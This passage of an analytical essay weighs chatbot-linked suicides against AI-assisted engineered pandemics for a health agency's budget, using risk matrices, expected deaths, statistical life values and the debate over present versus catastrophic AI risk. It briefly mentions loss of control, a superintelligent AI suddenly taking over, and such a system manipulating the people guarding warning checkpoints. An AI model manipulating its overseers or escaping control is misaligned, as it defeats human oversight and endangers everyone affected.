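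In February 2026 a UK parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the government keeps all the risks under review and already lists AI as a chronic risk. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still describes AI's evolving impact as chronic, though officials also consider how AI changes acute risks such as cyberattacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has criticized AI's absence from the acute risks.

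Such grids have serious faults even for events that belong on them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends abandoning the grids for fully quantitative methods. Four of these problems are easy to see here.

**Range compression** means very different risks get the same score. An epidemic that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a million both score 5 for impact.

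Many organizations score a risk's likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores. This can lead to **risk inversion**, in which the smaller risk looks larger. For example, a 10% chance of 500 deaths would score 4 × 4 = 16, and a 0.5% chance of a million deaths would score 2 × 5 = 10. The second risk scores lower, although its expected deaths are 5,000, compared with 50 for the first.

The scores are **ambiguous** because they depend on what counts as one event. If we force the chatbot suicides onto the grid, a single death scores 1 for impact, the 9 deaths in a year score 2, and the 45 deaths in five years score 3. The likelihood score also depends on the time limit, which is two years for a deliberate attack and five for an accident. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which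 is 0.6% over two years (a score of 2) and 1.5% over five years (a score of 3).

The grids can also leave out uncertainty. British officials do better than most, because they draw lines from each point to show how confident they are. For Righetti's scenario, the line would cover three of the five columns, because his 90% range over two years runs from about 0.3% to about 24%.

Officials must also judge which worst-case scenario is "reasonable". The 2025 register rated the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory as limited in impact and less than 0.2% likely, so the scenario presumably stops well short of a pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the register's pandemic scenario was still based on influenza and understated the possible harm. It wanted officials to consider what is feasible as well as what has happened before.

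British agencies disagree on whether a grid can handle an unknown disease. The 2026 guide gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", a catastrophic impact and a 5% to 25% chance over five years. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published a month earlier, used a similar method to place 22 risks on its own grid. It left out disease X because the agency did not consider the method appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". The agency expects such a disease to closely resemble one of the scenarios it did include. That expectation is reasonable for a natural virus, but less so for one that somebody designed to be different.

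These grids were built for emergency planning, and they are fairly good at it. A hospital manager who learns that a pandemic is both likely and catastrophic knows enough to check the supply of masks. But someone dividing a budget needs to know how much worse one risk is than another, and the grids discard that information.

### Comparing expected deaths in one state

Expected deaths keep that information. By Righetti's estimate, AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. If those deaths fall in proportion to population, our state's share is:

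12,000 × 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 9 deaths a year

At the national suicide rate, the state has about 880 suicides a year. Chatbots would match the pandemic if 1% of those suicides were attributable to them:

880 × 0.01 ≈ 9 deaths a year

The figure of 9 suicides comes from setting the two risks equal, and there is no evidence that it is the true number.

The chatbot deaths would occur every year, while the epidemic would most likely kill nobody for decades and then kill perhaps 700 or 7,000 people.

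Both inputs could easily be wrong. The table shows what share of suicides chatbots would have to cause to match different estimates of the pandemic risk.

| Additional expected deaths a year worldwide | Deaths a year in the state | Matching share of suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 0, if AI gives attackers no practical help | 0 | 0% |
| 6,000, from the medians of Righetti's reviewers | 4 | 0.5% |
| 12,000, from Righetti's own medians | 9 | 1% |
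| 50,000, from a rough estimate of his means | 37 | 4% |
| 300,000, near the top of his range | 220 | 25% |

The laboratory trial with novices gives some support to the first row, at least for the AI models of mid-2025. The fourth row comes closest to true expected deaths because it uses means.

National statistics put a rough upper limit on the share of suicides attributable to chatbots. If chatbots caused 25% of American suicides, that would be over 12,000 deaths a year, and the statistics would almost certainly show it. A share of 5% would be about 2,450 deaths, which is similar to the increase between 2020 and 2021 and could be hidden by other changes. The net share could also be negative, because chatbots may prevent more suicides than they cause. So the evidence allows anything from a net benefit to perhaps 5%. No comparable evidence sets an upper limit on the pandemic estimate.

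Two officials could read the same evidence and rank the risks differently without either making a mistake. Suppose one thinks chatbots cause 3% of suicides and uses Righetti's medians, which gives her 26 deaths a year from chatbots and 9 from the pandemic. The other thinks chatbots cause 0.5% and uses the means, which gives him 4 and 37. She ranks chatbots first by a factor of three, and he ranks the pandemic first by a factor of eight or nine.

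Splitting deaths in proportion to population is another weak assumption. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but its 1.2 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths were equal to about 6% of the world's excess deaths during the pandemic. If the next pandemic followed the same pattern, the state's share would rise from 9 deaths to about 13.

The comparison also leaves out harms on both sides. The suicide figure excludes psychosis and bad medical advice, while Righetti's model excludes laboratory accidents, attacks by governments and every catastrophe other than an epidemic. I think that the ranking is unsettled and that an official who claims to know which problem is bigger is going beyond the evidence.

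### What the next dollar buys

An agency can set a budget without settling which total is larger, because it needs to know the marginal value of each program. Similarly, the UK government's *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment* notes that higher priority in national security "does not automatically mean greater resources". Some capabilities cost more than others, and some already have enough money.

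Cutting the worldwide risk of an engineered pandemic by 1% would save an expected 120 lives a year, but only 0.09 of them in our state. Cutting deaths within the state by 1% if a pandemic came would save the same expected 0.09 lives there, and a state health department could do that much more easily, for instance by protecting nursing homes and distributing vaccines faster. If the department cares only about the state's residents, it should therefore concentrate on limiting deaths at home.

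If the department cares about everyone equally, a 1% cut in the worldwide risk is worth almost 1,400 times as much as a 1% cut in the state's deaths. This is a strong argument for someone to pay for prevention, but a weaker one for this department to do so, because national governments have far more influence over the risk.

Suppose a new program to reduce chatbot harms would cost $400,000 a year, the amount Maryland's health department estimated for its bill. How many deaths would the program have to prevent to be worth the money?

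American agencies answer such questions with the value per statistical life, which they base on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In the EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value per statistical life is $10 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's current figure as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million.

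$400,000 ÷ $14,100,000 ≈ 0.028 deaths a year

The program would pay for itself if it prevented one death every 35 years, or one every 16 years at the low value and one every 54 at the high value. If chatbots cause 9 suicides a year in the state, the program would have to prevent 0.3% of them. If they cause only 0.9, it would have to prevent about 3%, which still sounds achievable.

The same calculation applies to pandemic preparedness. If the expected toll is 9 deaths a year, a $400,000 program breaks even if it reduces that toll by 0.3%.

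Both programs easily meet the threshold of $14.1 million per life saved, but that doesn't establish which is better or whether either is the best use of the money. If crisis counsellors saved one life for every $2 million (a figure chosen only for illustration), spending the $400,000 on them would save 0.2 lives a year, seven times as many as the chatbot program needs to save to break even. A department with a fixed budget should compare its options with each other as well as with the threshold.

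The calculation also counts only the department's own costs. It omits what companies would spend to comply, and any harm to people who stop using a chatbot because of the new rules and find no other help.

Age makes some difference, though less than one might expect. Kearsley also gives a value of $611,000 for each year of life, at a 3% discount rate. On that basis, saving someone with 60 years left is worth about $17 million, and saving someone with 12 years left about $6 million. Counting years would favor the chatbot program if it mostly helped teenagers and the next pandemic mostly killed old people, but the 1918 influenza killed many young adults.

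### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

The same method can justify enormous national spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to events that would kill at least 5 billion people, far above the 100,000-death threshold used so far. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these estimates give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade.

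They list measures that the American government could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

With 5 billion deaths among fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. From there the calculation is short:

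0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life in 2021. The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade. Even so, the benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

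The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley have no data on how well the measures would work, and support the figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, which they call a low bar.

How easily the measures break even depends on the size of the original risk. Under the cautious assumptions, they must reduce the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, that means removing one-thirtieth of it, which seems plausible. If the risk is a tenth of that size, they would have to remove a third of it. Ord's estimates are high by some standards. His 10% for AI is about 25 times the 0.4% chance that the median superforecaster gave for human extinction from AI by 2100, although an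 existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

I find the case for pandemic measures much stronger than the case for the whole package, because it can do without Ord's numbers entirely. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year:

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion

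Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year, so the measures would have to prevent one in five. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to prevent more than that and to cost less than $32 billion a year. How many pandemics the measures would prevent is still a guess, but the probability and the damage are both based on a past event.

A good case for spending the first $400 billion does not by itself justify spending another $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total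 risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is added second would reduce it by only 0.25 points.

### Objections to counting expected deaths

All of these calculations multiply a probability by a number of deaths, and some people think that is the wrong way to make such decisions.

One worry is that tiny, invented probabilities can outweigh everything else. If someone claims there is a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model will kill everyone this year, that comes to 8,200 expected deaths, about four times Righetti's baseline of 2,000 for bioterrorism, and nobody can prove that the chance is lower. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return an astronomically large reward that you can't rule out.

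An agency can guard against baseless probabilities by asking where each one came from. Righetti's figures are based partly on the number of trained biologists and the history of epidemics, though some of the other inputs are shaky. No evidence supports the one-in-a-million figure, which could as easily have been one in a billion. The agency should also ask how much its own program would change the probability. If nobody can describe how the disaster would happen, the agency can't tell whether its program would make it more or less likely.

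This answers the objection fairly well for engineered pandemics. Estimates of their annual probability run from about 0.1% to 1%, similar to that of many of the events governments already plan for. The answer is less satisfying for loss of control, because although the probabilities experts give are not tiny there either, they depend much more on personal judgement.

Another objection is that averages don't show the worst case. An average of 9 deaths a year would not justify adding even one hospital bed, but an epidemic that killed 7,000 people in one winter would overwhelm every hospital in the state. More people would then die because heart attack patients could not get treatment.

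An agency needs the worst case when it decides how many ventilators to store or how many nurses to train. But it can't rank risks by the worst case alone, because almost every risk has a terrible one if the scenario is extended far enough. The British practice of excluding "highly unlikely" scenarios doesn't solve this, because in Righetti's model about half of the average comes from the worst 5% of results, the kind officials would be tempted to discard.

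An agency may also reasonably want to pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. It should then state how much more. For example, if it counts each death in a catastrophe as two, the state's 9 expected deaths become 18, and everyone can see how the extra weight affects the ranking.

Many people also believe that we owe more to a particular person in danger than to a statistical one. When miners are trapped underground, people don't decide whether to rescue them by comparing the cost with a value of $14.1 million per life. The EPA explains that the value of a statistical life does not measure what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death. On this view, an agency owes more to a teenager who is now telling a chatbot about suicide than to the unknown victims of a future epidemic.

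I think this argument is right about the teenager but supports less than it seems to. When an agency writes a rule for chatbots, it doesn't know which users the rule will save. Those users are as statistical as the people who might die in an epidemic, and in both cases we learn the victims' names only after prevention fails. The duty to identifiable people is a good reason to keep the crisis line staffed, regardless of the expected deaths, but it doesn't determine how the agency should divide its prevention budget.

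The hardest question is how much weight to give future generations. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. If an agency accepted that argument, even a very small chance of extinction would outweigh every suicide in the state.

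Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as cutting Social Security and most medical care to pay for underground colonies, for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, and many don't share the argument's premise. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. About 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025.

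Someone could accept the point about voters and still think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses something. People who aren't longtermists can believe it would be especially terrible for one generation to end human history. Shulman and Thornley would count such beliefs to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. In our state of 6 million, $5 each would come to $30 million, or 75 times the cost of the chatbot program. A health department shouldn't assume that its residents would pay this, but it could ask them.

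## Acting on both at once or one after the other

The evidence does not show whether chatbots or AI-assisted pandemics will kill more people, so an agency cannot simply start with the bigger problem. Varma thought agencies should act on both at once. Other writers have argued that one risk should come first, but disagree about which.

Much of this argument dates from 2023, after AI scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The argument was about AI policy in general, and only some of it applies to a health agency.

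### Present harms first

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is probably the best-known argument for this order. The journal's editors worried that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens the arguments for regulating them. They also objected that talk of doom lets a rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

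*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, relies more on scarcity. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and institutions have limited attention and money. Researchers have already documented many present harms and proposed remedies, whereas plans based on distant forecasts are likely to be wrong. The essay compares the risk of extinction from AI to that of an asteroid strike. A large asteroid could wipe us out, but we spend little on preventing this because it is unlikely and problems such as climate change need the money more.

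This is a reasonable argument for a health department that already can't fill its nursing posts. But Richards and colleagues argued against making extinction by a superintelligent AI a global priority. They supported some research on that risk, and they listed pandemics among the pressing problems that focusing on it might distract people from. A department that prepares for an engineered pandemic could agree with nearly everything they wrote.

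The claim that talk of doom helps AI companies is harder to assess. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the claim into premises and found little support for most of them. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about doom. They also note that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products.

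Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so this assessment is not entirely neutral. But Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people with ties to AI companies also argue for putting present harms first. An agency can't learn much about either risk by asking who benefits from the discussion.

Some people think that work on present problems would also prevent AI catastrophes, because a catastrophe would require human carelessness or malice, which we should be reducing anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody has to study the disaster scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. They add that anyone who thinks working on both would take too many resources needs to show this.

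*Nature*'s critics and defenders also disagree about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the executives who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres if they really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but for a health agency, the urgency of a risk depends on both when the harm might arrive and how long it takes to prepare.

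### Catastrophe first

The case for addressing catastrophic risks first rests on the size of the loss and its permanence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarizes the usual reasoning, from Nick Bostrom, that preventing an existential catastrophe can be extremely valuable even if the catastrophe is unlikely. An agency that neglects harms from chatbots for three years can change course in the fourth, although that is too late for the people who died. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI is dangerous, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

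In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) tries to give scientists a memorable slogan for part of this reasoning. His principle is that the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

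Price thinks that *Nature*'s editors ignored this principle when they dismissed warnings from leading AI scientists as "fearmongering". If the scientists are wrong, we waste some effort, but if the editors are wrong, everyone could die. The editors therefore needed much stronger evidence than the scientists did, and he doubts they had it.

How low should the bar be? Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He does not say what would count as a "flight" for AI. If we take it to be one year, the tolerable risk of an event that kills everyone is 1 in 10 million a year, which in expected deaths is:

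8.2 billion ÷ 10 million = 820 deaths a year

The same 820 deaths can set the bar for a smaller catastrophe. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, so its bar would be:

820 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.033% a year, or about 1 in 3,000

Righetti's baseline estimate for bioterrorism, with no further help from AI, was 0.15% a year, more than four times as high. Extinction from AI also clears its bar of 1 in 10 million a year. Even the median superforecaster's estimate, a 0.4% chance by 2100, works out at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year.

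A risk can deserve attention without being the top priority. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Emergency rooms still treat less urgent injuries, such as broken arms. Price wants people to work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because early decisions about a technology can limit later choices.

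The irreversibility argument also applies poorly to health agencies. It is most persuasive for loss of control over AI, which a health department can do least about, and less persuasive for pandemics, from which society would probably recover. And an agency that tried to finish with catastrophic risks first would never address the harms from chatbots, because no amount of work will reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic to zero.

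### The case for acting on both

Heather Ashby, a national security specialist, thinks that the whole choice is a mistake. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, urges governments to address both kinds of risk instead of arguing that limited resources prevent it. But resources are limited, and an agency needs a reason to spread them over two problems. The case for doing so has four premises:

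1. Preparedness takes years to build, and an agency cannot buy it once an emergency has started.
2. The people whom AI is harming now cannot wait.
3. Neither problem has an end date after which work on the other could begin.
4. Small harms that nobody addresses may make a catastrophe more likely, or make it worse.

**Preparedness takes years.** In 2003 the US federal government tried to vaccinate 500,000 health workers against smallpox within 30 days, in case terrorists released the virus. The vaccine already existed, but the congressional watchdog GAO reported in *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) that only 31,297 people had received it after ten weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found that officials had no time to finish or test many parts of the program. The system for recording vaccinations and side effects started three weeks late.

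The low numbers partly reflect people's choices. Many volunteers feared side effects, and hundreds of hospitals did not take part because the government called an attack unlikely. More people would presumably volunteer during a real outbreak. The missing data system and the untested screening forms are better evidence, because an outbreak would not have sped up building the system or testing the forms.

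Some preparations can safely wait. Smallpox vaccine protects most people even when given within three days after exposure, so some doctors argued that health workers didn't need it until a case appeared. By July 2004 D.A. Henderson, a federal adviser, agreed that vaccinating emergency workers in advance was no longer necessary, because the country had enough vaccine for everyone and many cities were better prepared. Waiting had become reasonable because others had already made the vaccine and trained staff to give it.

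A long lead time means that an agency cannot wait for a warning before it prepares for pandemics, but it is not by itself a reason to start on pandemics before chatbots. Suppose that a laboratory network takes five years to build and that the chance of an epidemic is the same every year. A warning would have to come five years before the epidemic for the network to be ready in time. But an agency that starts the network five years late loses five years of protection, just as it would lose five years of benefits by starting a chatbot program five years late.

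An agency that deals with present harms and waits for a warning sign before turning to catastrophic risks could act too late. Richards and colleagues describe "checkpoints" on the way to an AI catastrophe, such as a fully automated economy or the building of autonomous weapons of mass destruction, that would signal that the risk had become pressing. An automated economy would be hard to miss. But the first clear sign of an engineered pandemic might be the first patients, and experts can misjudge when earlier signs will appear, as most did with the virology test. Swoboda and colleagues add that checkpoints would be of little use once superintelligence existed, because such a system could probably manipulate the people guarding them.

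Few people dispute that those already being harmed by AI need help now, but this supports immediate action only if the agency has something useful to do. For chatbots, there is little evidence on which safeguards work. Testing a safeguard would count as action and would also show whether wider action is worthwhile.

**Neither problem will end.** Companies release new chatbots every few months, so an agency that made this year's products safe would have to check next year's. The pandemic threat will last as long as people can alter viruses. An agency that waits to finish one task before starting the other will therefore never start the second. It could instead fund work on present harms first each year and spend what is left on pandemics, but in a poor department there may be nothing left.

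Even if all four premises are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion. Suppose that each staff post devoted to pandemics prevents 0.2 expected deaths a year and each one devoted to chatbots prevents 0.1, however many posts there are. A department with ten posts should then put all ten on pandemics, which would prevent 2 expected deaths a year, compared with 1.5 if it split them evenly. Acting on both makes sense when the first post on a problem achieves more than the later ones. If the first chatbot post prevented 0.3 expected deaths a year, moving one person from pandemics to chatbots would be a gain. The first post often does achieve more, because agencies can do the easiest and most useful tasks first, but they need to check that this is true in their case.

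### How small harms could contribute to a large one

The fourth premise, that small harms can contribute to a catastrophe, has a bold version and a modest one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents the bold version, an "accumulative" path in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. Climate change works in a similar way, since each emission is minor but the total can do irreversible damage. Most discussions of AI catastrophe are instead about a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent AI suddenly taking over.

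On the accumulative path, AI first causes local trouble in one system, such as the job market. The trouble spreads to other systems that depend on that system, and feedback makes it worse. For example, governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Eventually society reaches a threshold beyond which even a small disturbance can cause a large and sudden change.

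Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer trust the authorities enough to cooperate in repairing the damage. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

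One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is true, but connections also let countries help each other, and COVID-19 came nowhere near ending civilization. The scenario also includes a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so we can't tell how much the earlier damage contributed. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the probability of such a collapse and calls for simulations to test the idea.

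The everyday harms that matter in this account are those that damage trust and public information. Most others that concern a health agency have no obvious place in it. A suicide, for example, is a tragedy for a family, but it does not make a power grid more fragile.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim that is more useful to a health agency. They treat present AI as a **risk factor**, meaning something that may not be a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop new biological weapons. For pandemics, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus on misinformation. Quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if enough people cooperate, which depends on trust. False claims about COVID-19 vaccines spread widely on social media, where AI systems choose what people see.

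They wrote before ChatGPT existed. A chatbot that gives wrong advice about vaccines could have the same effect. But chatbots may also correct false beliefs, so the overall effect could go either way.

A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. In the invented state of 6 million people, a proportional share of America's 1.2 million COVID-19 deaths is about 21,000. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is:

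21,000 × 0.01 = 210 deaths a year

If false information from AI made such a pandemic 5% deadlier, it would add about 10 expected deaths a year, close to the 9 suicides assumed for chatbots. The 5% is invented, but a harm that kills nobody directly could still matter as much as one that does. Most of the effect would come through natural pandemics, which are more likely than engineered ones. The premise is therefore a good reason to work on health misinformation, but it has little bearing on the other everyday harms.

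### A small local agency

The case for acting on both is different for a county health department with 12 employees. Preparedness takes years, but national governments are responsible for most of the slow and expensive work, such as developing vaccines and filling stockpiles. The county has to know which nursing homes need help first, where it could run a vaccination clinic and which laboratory would test its samples. A few people can work this out within weeks and update it each year.

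Residents being harmed by chatbots can't wait for a national policy. The county has no power over the companies, but it can teach school nurses and crisis workers to ask about chatbots. The point about the lack of an end date applies to agencies of every size. The argument about trust does too, and it may be stronger in a county, where residents may know the health officer personally.

In a small department, the first hours spent on a problem are often not the most productive, because many tasks take a minimum amount of time to yield anything. Someone with one afternoon a week for AI and biosecurity would spend most of it reading other people's reports. Price thinks limited resources are a reason for a joined-up approach, because specialization can be inefficient. That may be right for researchers and national governments, but a county may do better to specialize or to take tasks in turn.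 It could revise its outbreak plan in the spring and train its crisis workers in the autumn.

Public health agencies can together act on both risks at once, even if some agencies act on only one. Before the county leaves something out, it should confirm that the state has taken it on.

### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The main objection to acting on both at once is that one problem will take attention from the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024.

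In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. In Study 1, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In Study 2, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. Study 3 used all three measures.

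The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
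| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and in most comparisons they did not make people less worried about present harms. In Study 1, they also slightly increased worry about present harms. All groups in Study 3 still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

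The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which we would expect if talk of doom were a distraction. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it we would expect three or four to look significant by chance even if none of the effects were real (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). Study 3 was larger and found a small, non-significant rise, so chance could plausibly explain the fall in Study 2. But Study 3 had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one, so it was not an exact repeat.

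These experiments measured public opinion in 2024, shortly after people had read five headlines. They did not examine agency budgets or the effects that years of alarming news might have. Survey respondents can rate both risks highly, but a health director who spends money on one has less to spend on the other.

Legislators face more of a trade-off than survey participants do, but Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that catastrophic risks had distracted legislators from present harms. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians were still acting on present harms, but they don't show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

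Current emergencies can also distract from catastrophic risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite writers who feared that COVID-19 was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. A health agency probably has more reason to worry about this than about the reverse, since its current emergencies involve patients and attract reporters.

### What happened to staff and budgets

The 2003 smallpox program is a good test of crowding out, because local health departments had to prepare for the deliberate release of a virus while doing their usual work. Two months before the program began, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the departments to pay for it with bioterrorism grants they had already received. According to GAO, by March 2003 they had committed all but about 7% of that money to other bioterrorism projects.

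The CDC's director had estimated the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person. In surveys of state and local officials, the average cost of the whole process, from planning to follow-up, was $265 and $204 a person. Vaccinating 500,000 people would cost $6.5 million at $13 each and $102 million at $204 each.

In one survey, about 53% of the local agencies that responded said they had diverted resources from other services, such as childhood immunization, to smallpox and other bioterrorism work, and 79% said smallpox work was harming their other preparations for bioterrorism. Health departments in 182 jurisdictions had delayed or canceled clinics, according to Infection Control Today's *NACCHO official says unfunded smallpox vaccination program hurts readiness*. CBS News reported that Memphis had put some childhood immunizations and diabetes screenings on hold and that Camden County,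 New Jersey, had canceled family planning clinics.

The United States had vaccinated 39,579 civilians against smallpox by the end of July 2004, about 8% of the original target. Government Executive's *The Smallpox Shuffle* (2004) reports that the health secretary had nevertheless called the country's smallpox preparation "a huge success".

The survey figures are limited because they come from an association of local health officials that was complaining about the lack of funding, and because they count the agencies that diverted resources, not the children who missed a vaccine. The crowding out was real, but these figures don't measure how much illness it caused.

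Preparedness money helped more when it was new and less narrowly targeted. In 2002 the federal government offered health departments an additional $918 million for general bioterrorism preparedness, including disease surveillance, laboratories and training. Researchers who visited 12 communities starting in autumn 2002 found stronger public health infrastructure, better communication and only modest disruption, according to the Center for Studying Health System Change's *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* As the visits continued into 2003, they heard growing concern that smallpox vaccination was taking resources from routine immunization, health promotion and screening.

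Unlike the earlier grants, the smallpox program relied on redirected money, covered one disease and had a one-month deadline. Any of these differences could explain the damage, and 12 communities are too few to separate their effects. An agency that is urgently ordered to prepare for AI-assisted bioterrorism, but given no money to do it, risks similar damage.

Even the smallpox program may have helped with another disease. In May and June 2003, pet prairie dogs spread monkeypox in six states, causing 71 reported cases. Doctors had recently learned about poxviruses, and trained vaccinators and vaccine were available nearby. Thirty people received smallpox vaccine to stop the spread. But nobody reported the first cases to the CDC for 13 days, and according to the Institute of Medicine, the evidence that smallpox preparation helped is anecdotal.

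Vaccination campaigns in Africa show how much routine work a special effort can displace. *Comparison of school based and supplemental vaccination strategies*, a systematic review, reports that the number of children receiving routine vaccines fell by 71–74% during a ten-day meningitis campaign in Mali in 2010. *Meningococcal vaccine introduction in Mali through mass campaigns*, by Mounier-Jack and colleagues, found that 12 of the 18 health facilities studied had stopped routine vaccination or had no record of any. Clinics had sent staff to supervise the campaign and moved routine vaccines elsewhere to free their refrigerators for the campaign.

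Other campaigns disrupted routine services far less. During a three-week measles campaign in South Africa, clinics weighed 8% fewer children, and a two-day school vaccination program in Rwanda had no effect on routine immunization. The interruption in Mali was severe but short, so if none of the children came back later, the loss would have been about 2% of a year's routine vaccinations (0.72 × 10/365 ≈ 0.02).

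Emergencies can disrupt routine work for much longer than campaigns do. During the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, clinics closed, health workers died and many patients stayed away for fear of infection.

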